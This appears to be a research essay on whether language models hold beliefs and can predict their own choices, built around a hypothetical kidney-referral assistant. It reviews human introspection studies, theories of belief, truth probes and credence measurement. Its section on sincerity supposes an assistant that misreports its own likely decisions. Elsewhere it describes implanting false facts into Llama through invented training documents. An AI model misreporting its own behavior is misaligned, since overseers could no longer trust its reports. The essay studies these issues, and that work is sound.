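People are often wrong about what influences their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

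In another study, people rated a job applicant after reading about her. Being told that she had spilled coffee during her interview greatly changed their ratings of her flexibility, but they weren't aware of its effect. In such studies, people's accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what affects people.

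The stockings study can't show which shoppers were wrong. If position had no effect, each pair should have attracted about 25 percent of the choices, so position need only have changed about a fifth of all choices to produce the results. Many of the shoppers who denied its influence may have been right. Wilson later conceded that the argument didn't apply to responses that people produce consciously. He wrote that people do have privileged access to the causes of those responses.

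In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared students' predictions about themselves and their peers with what students did. Before a charity's daffodil sale at Cornell University, 83 percent of students predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and students expected, on average, that 56 percent of their peers would. In fact, 43 percent did. In another study, students predicted how much of a $5 payment they and their peers would give to charity. On average, they predicted $2.44 for themselves and $1.83 for their peers, while students who had the real choice gave $1.53.

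The students' predictions about their peers were much closer to how students really behaved. Epley and Dunning traced part of the difference to how people use information about others. Participants who learned how other people had behaved used that information to predict their peers but largely ignored it when predicting themselves.

People may still know something special about themselves. Epley and Dunning later reported in *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006) that self-predictions were more biased than predictions about others, but better at distinguishing people who would act from those who wouldn't. A model with the same combination would make predictions that correlate well with its behavior but are poorly calibrated.

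### A fair standard for a model

It would be unfair to conclude that an assistant has no beliefs about kidney disease because it fails to notice the effect of a warning flag, since nobody concludes from the stockings study that the shoppers had no beliefs about stockings. To show that a model knows its own mind in the way people do, it should be enough for the model to do about as well as people on similar tasks, by any reliable method. People can use general knowledge, memories of their past behavior and imagined cases, so the model should be allowed to use them too.

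Some of the tests in earlier sections are stricter than this. Nobody requires a doctor to predict her own referrals better than a near-twin who has studied thousands of them. That comparison is the right test of whether a model has privileged access, but a model that fails it may still have ordinary self-knowledge.

If the clinic wants to rely on the assistant's warnings about its own behavior, the right comparison is still an outsider who learns from the assistant's records, not human performance. An assistant that overestimated its own diligence as much as the students overestimated their generosity would be humanlike but unsafe to rely on.

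The clinic could also give its doctors the same task. They would decide whether to refer a set of patients and predict how particular edits to the charts would change their decisions. Several weeks later, they would judge the edited charts, mixed in with many others so that they would be unlikely to remember their predictions. Each doctor could decide on a given chart only once or twice, so the clinic would have to pool the results over many charts. It would then have human scores for the same edits and a record of which influences only the doctors missed.

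## When the results justify saying that a model believes something

It is an open question whether the assistant has beliefs about kidney disease, as the clinic's doctors clearly do. The answer depends partly on what a belief is. On some accounts, a good self-prediction score is part of having a belief, while on others it is only indirect evidence of one.

### Belief as what best predicts action

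Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett think a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior makes good sense as that of a rational agent who has them. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett says any system whose behavior we can predict well by treating it as such an agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the idea to language models in 2025. As Smolin and Wilder quote them, a system has particular beliefs and desires only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well".

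A tester can judge whether the results are sufficient by comparing the belief hypothesis with a simpler one. Suppose the rule "refers every patient with a flagged lab value" predicts 88 percent of the assistant's choices on ordinary charts, and a credence about kidney disease predicts 90 percent. The credence adds almost no predictive power. If the tester then varies the flag independently of the medical evidence, and the rule predicts 52 percent of choices while the credence predicts 87 percent, the tester has good reason to attribute a belief to the assistant.

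An interpreter also has to assume some desires, because whether the assistant makes a referral depends on what it is trying to achieve as well as on its credence. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that models tend to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursue goals given in the prompt. The clinic's instruction about how bad it is to miss a case gives the assistant a goal of this second kind.

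An interpretationist treats self-predictions as further behavior to explain. Suppose the assistant's referrals fit a credence of 25 percent, but it wrongly predicts that it would decline. The interpreter can keep the credence and add that the assistant misjudges its own caution. This explanation is more complicated but can still be the best available. Correct self-predictions strengthen the case for belief, but the assistant's choices are the most important evidence.

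Someone who finds "belief" too strong a word can use "quasi-belief" instead. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers credits models with quasi-beliefs, meaning that they behave as if they had beliefs, whether or not they really do.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2013) argues in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* that to believe something is mainly to fit a stereotype, the pattern of behavior and reactions that ordinary people associate with that belief. Someone who believes that the woman has kidney disease would refer her, expect abnormal test results, be surprised by a normal ultrasound and say that she is probably ill. They would also usually say that they would refer her. On this account, a correct self-prediction is one of the dispositions that make up the belief, as well as evidence of it.

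The stereotype also includes feelings such as surprise. Schwitzgebel insists in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that dispositions to feel and think count alongside dispositions to act. The self-prediction test can't show whether an assistant feels surprise, so even a perfect score would leave part of the stereotype untested. Schwitzgebel asks for a match only "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects", and people can disagree about whether a system without feelings matches well enough.

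A partial match can be an "in-between" case, in which it is not quite right either to say that someone has the belief or to deny it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced what looks like such a case. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents per false fact, mixed with ordinary web pages. They taught one version that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false.

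The clinic's assistant could be similar. If its referrals and stated probabilities fit a credence of 45 percent but it keeps predicting that it would decline, a dispositionalist can describe which parts of the stereotype it matches. There may be no further fact about whether it really believes she is ill.

### Belief as a state inside the model

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes Schwitzgebel's contrast between "superficial" and "deep" accounts of belief. Superficial accounts, such as Schwitzgebel's, identify belief with a surface pattern, while deep accounts identify it with whatever causes that pattern. *Superficialism About Belief* illustrates an odd consequence of the most extreme superficial view, which is that a block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved exactly like someone who believes this.

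Representationalists avoid this result by requiring an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a state in a language model, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

| Standard | Requirement | What the kidney test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Whether stated probabilities and referrals fit the patients' diagnoses |
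| Coherence | It is consistent, survives rewording and extends to combinations such as "A and B" | Whether answers about related claims fit together |
| Uniformity | It takes the same form across subjects | Very little, even if the tester repeats the test on other subjects |
| Use | The model uses it as a belief when working out what to write | Whether choices change as they would if it did |

The last column covers only behavior. To apply the standards properly, researchers have to find a candidate state inside the model. They usually do this with a probe, a small program trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity.

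Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows why we can't judge a probe by accuracy alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had built probes that could tell true statements from false ones, but had not included negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence is not enough either, because properties other than truth, such as being what most Westerners believe, are also coherent. On uniformity, they cite evidence that models may represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences, even when both are about cities.

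Their standard of use is closest to what the self-prediction test is meant to measure. They imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain, then changing its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using that state. In the clinic, a researcher could find a state that seems to encode the probability of kidney disease and lower that probability without changing the chart the assistant reads. If the state is a credence, then the assistant's stated probability, self-prediction and referral rate should all fall, and it should still refer more patients when a missed case would be more harmful.

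In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behavior alone could reveal stable beliefs, because models had a narrow range of behavior and nobody could pay them for an honest bet. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this objection, because a capable model's answers to many kinds of question about one patient fit a single number. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further, arguing that internal methods are too fragile to establish beliefs unless researchers ground them in behavior.

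Slocum and colleagues found an example of this fragility. Besides training models on false facts, they tried asserting the facts in the prompt. Ordinary truth probes then mostly classified the false claims as true, but the models often abandoned those claims when another model argued against them over four turns. Internal and behavioral evidence are stronger together than either is alone, because a researcher who relied only on the probes would have credited the models with beliefs that they soon gave up.

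### Whether the numbers are credences

Describing a model as 25 percent confident that the woman is ill is more specific than saying it has a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about such descriptions:

- Semantic: researchers who describe a model's confidence generally mean it literally.
- Metaphysical: it is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
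- Epistemic: even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give answers that are generally false.

Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps cause behavior. Many economists use the word for a number that summarizes an agent's choices, whether or not such a state exists. In that weaker sense, an assistant whose referrals fit a credence of 25 percent already has that credence.

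They doubt three methods of measuring a model's credence: asking the model for a number, asking the same question many times, and reading the probabilities it gives to possible answers. A model asked for a number may give a different one on each run. Repetition averages out this variation, but nobody has explained why the spread of answers should match a credence. An assistant that is 70 percent sure the woman is ill could reasonably answer "yes" every time.

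The results also depend on the temperature at which the software picks tokens. For a choice between two one-word answers,

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

If the assistant refers the woman 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds of referral are 4 to 1. They rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, at 2, though the assistant's belief about her kidneys presumably stays the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, usually 1, and sampling from all possible tokens.

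Reading the probabilities of the answers avoids sampling but raises another problem, because they can be turned into a credence in more than one way. Suppose someone asks the assistant whether the woman has kidney disease, and it gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent, "absolutely" 10, "no" 20, "probably" 6 and irrelevant words the other 4. Its credence could be 60 percent, counting only "yes", or 70 percent, counting "absolutely" as well. Dividing that 70 by the 90 percent total for yes and no answers gives 78 percent. None of these methods uses the 6 percent for "probably", and there is no obvious rule for including it. Rewording the question would also change the figures.

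The edited charts avoid part of this problem. The tester can infer a credence from the cost ratio at which the assistant is equally likely to refer a patient or decline, instead of from how often it refers. If the answer is a single word with no written reasoning, changing the temperature doesn't move that point, because temperature raises the odds to a power, which leaves odds of 1 to 1 unchanged. The tester still has to assume that the assistant weighs the costs as instructed.

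Keeling and Street grant that credences could explain what models can do, but they note that learned statistical patterns in language could explain it too. They also point out that a probe could predict which statements are true by detecting something like a desire, if the model's desires happened to match the truth. Varying the evidence and the payoffs separately makes a desire a less likely explanation of the assistant's choices, but a researcher has to change an internal state to show that it causes those choices.

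### Believing without predicting oneself

Dogs and infants give us a reason not to require self-prediction for belief. A dog can believe that its owner is at the door without being able to tell anyone what it would have done if nobody had knocked. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that explaining animals' behavior by their beliefs is standard practice. Interpretationists also don't require consciousness or any particular kind of internal state for belief.

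Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, because he thought that belief requires the concept of belief. But people can meet that condition without accurately predicting their own choices. The Cornell students who overestimated how likely they were to buy a daffodil at the charity sale certainly had beliefs about the sale.

A model can fail the test and still have beliefs. A dog fails because it can't understand the question, but the assistant can, so its failure needs another explanation. The assistant may be unable to ignore something it has read, it may describe how a good assistant ought to behave rather than predict its own behavior, or it may have nothing stable to report. The last explanation is unlikely if its referrals still respond sensibly to evidence and costs. If they change with the wording and barely respond to the evidence, the wrong predictions are one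 more sign that no credence guides these decisions.

### Predicting oneself without believing

A system could learn its own behavior as a list of facts. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on Qwen's record, and it learned such facts about Qwen, but this doesn't show that it shared Qwen's beliefs. If the assistant learned about itself in the same way, one mechanism would make its referrals and another would retrieve the facts it had learned about them. Deleting those facts would leave the referrals unchanged.

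Testing with new edits rules out the simplest form of memorization, in which the assistant has memorized an answer for every possible chart. If a chart has 20 findings with five possible values each, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible charts, which is too many for any assistant to memorize. The assistant could still have memorized a rule such as "this assistant refers patients above 1.2", which covers a great many charts.

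The best reply is that such a list would have to keep growing. It would need rules for creatinine, urine protein, family history and their combinations, plus a correction for every change in the costs. It would also have to match the probabilities that the assistant states when nobody has asked about referrals. A much simpler explanation of the same results is that the assistant makes a single internal assessment of how likely disease is and uses it for the choice, the prediction and the stated probability.

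A tester can estimate how much weight this reply deserves. Suppose that on new, unrelated edits, a shared assessment would make 90 percent of self-predictions correct, and a list of learned rules would make 70 percent correct. If the assistant gets 18 of 20 right, that result is about ten times as likely under a shared assessment:

(0.9/0.7)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.3)² ≈ 10

This evidence is substantial but not overwhelming, and it is weaker if the edits resemble each other. It is stronger if the assistant's predictions and referrals both change after training on documents about a harmful drug that never mention the assistant.

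The reply is stronger evidence for a shared state than for a belief. The shared state might only be a response to a warning flag. The tester can check this with unrelated evidence and different stakes. The assistant might also be working out what a typical doctor would think, which would usually fit the evidence too. To test for this, the tester can pick charts where the assistant's stated probabilities differ from those of a panel of doctors, and check which probabilities its referrals match.

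### Who would hold the belief

The clinic runs one trained model in thousands of separate conversations, and in each it plays the character of a careful clinical assistant. A belief about the woman could belong to the trained model, to the model as it runs in one conversation, or to the character.

This belief probably doesn't belong to the trained model, because the woman's chart appears only in the conversation. But the model learned in training that high creatinine can indicate kidney disease, so it can use that knowledge in any conversation. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds external memory as another place for beliefs. If an agent keeps notes about its patients, most of what it believes about them could survive a change of model, although the new model might use the notes differently.

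Beckmann and Butlin argue for treating a single conversation as the believer. While a model writes, it can use internal results from earlier in the text, which can contain more information than the words do. In one experiment they describe, Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", and a pattern for "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model that took over halfway through would have only the words and might choose another rhyme. They conclude that switching models probably replaces one mind with another. Chalmers instead identifies the believer with the thread of conversation, so it survives the switch.

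Because the tester uses fresh contexts, the model makes the prediction in one conversation and the choice in another. If each conversation is a separate believer, a "self-prediction" is strictly a prediction about another believer that has read a slightly different chart. The score can still show whether the two share a way of assessing patients. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of separate lines of reasoning suggests that some of what guides a decision is common to all conversations about a patient, and some is specific to one conversation.

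The third candidate is the character. Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares a model fresh from initial training to an author who has to understand the psychology of the characters in a story. An author can write a doctor who is sure a patient is ill without sharing that opinion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues for ascribing mental states to the character because doing so is an efficient way to predict the conversation, and because several models can sustain the same character.

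Whether a change of character also changes what a model treats as true seems to depend on how deep the change goes. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which a single internal direction marked claims as true or false, but the claims it marked as true varied with the character. In another study, playing a historical figure such as Charles Darwin left the model's representations of what is true mostly intact, while training that made a model broadly malicious changed them more. So a model playing a doctor who distrusts blood tests may decline to refer the woman but still represent her as probably ill.

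The clinic can check this by giving the assistant that role, then asking it to drop the role and say how likely disease is. If it gives its original probability again, the doubt was part of the role. The tester should also use the same role instructions when collecting stated probabilities, self-predictions and choices. Otherwise, the tester may compare one character's predictions with another's decisions.

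### Whether the answer is sincere

An assistant may know what it would do and say something else. Suppose it has been instructed to reassure people, if they ask, that it orders few tests. It might correctly work out that it would refer the woman, then answer that it would not. The tester would record a wrong prediction and could wrongly conclude that the assistant didn't know what it would do.

Accurate numbers don't guarantee sincerity either. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could state well-calibrated probabilities just by imitating a calibrated person. Sincerity also presupposes belief, because a speaker is insincere only if they say something they don't believe. The tester therefore needs separate evidence of what the assistant expects to do before calling its answer a lie.

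A tester can get such evidence by removing the model's reason to mislead. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer "according to what you actually believe". Models that had learned a false fact from documents usually kept asserting it, while models that had only read it in a prompt often stopped. The clinic could similarly tell its assistant to ignore any instructions about how to describe itself, and ask again. A changed answer would not be enough, since models often change their answers under pressure. But if the new predictions fit the referrals much better than the old ones, the assistant had better information about itself than it first gave.

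### What each result supports

The table lists results from weaker to stronger evidence, followed by two kinds of failure. Each row applies only if there were enough runs to rule out chance.

| Result on the kidney charts | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant predicts the effects of ordinary edits correctly | It has some way of anticipating its choices | It knows anything specific to itself |
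| It is also right where other models choose differently | It has information about its own behavior | It has privileged access, or a belief about the patient |
| It beats a near-twin trained on the same records | It uses something that the records and a close resemblance can't supply | It represents its own mental states |
| Its choices follow evidence and costs as one credence would | It believes something about the patient, on an interpretationist account | It can report that belief, or has a particular internal state |
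| Stated probabilities, predictions and choices also change together on new kinds of edit | It matches much of the stereotype of a believer, and a shared state probably lies behind all three | The shared state is a credence in Keeling and Street's sense, or the assistant will be sincere where nobody can check |
| Changing one internal state moves all three as a changed credence would | It has a belief on a representational account, at least about this subject | It has feelings, or holds all its beliefs in the same form |
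| Its choices fit one credence but its self-predictions are wrong | It predicts itself badly, or answers insincerely | It has no belief about the patient |
| Neither its choices nor its predictions respond sensibly to the evidence | No stable credence about kidney disease guides these decisions | It has no beliefs about anything |
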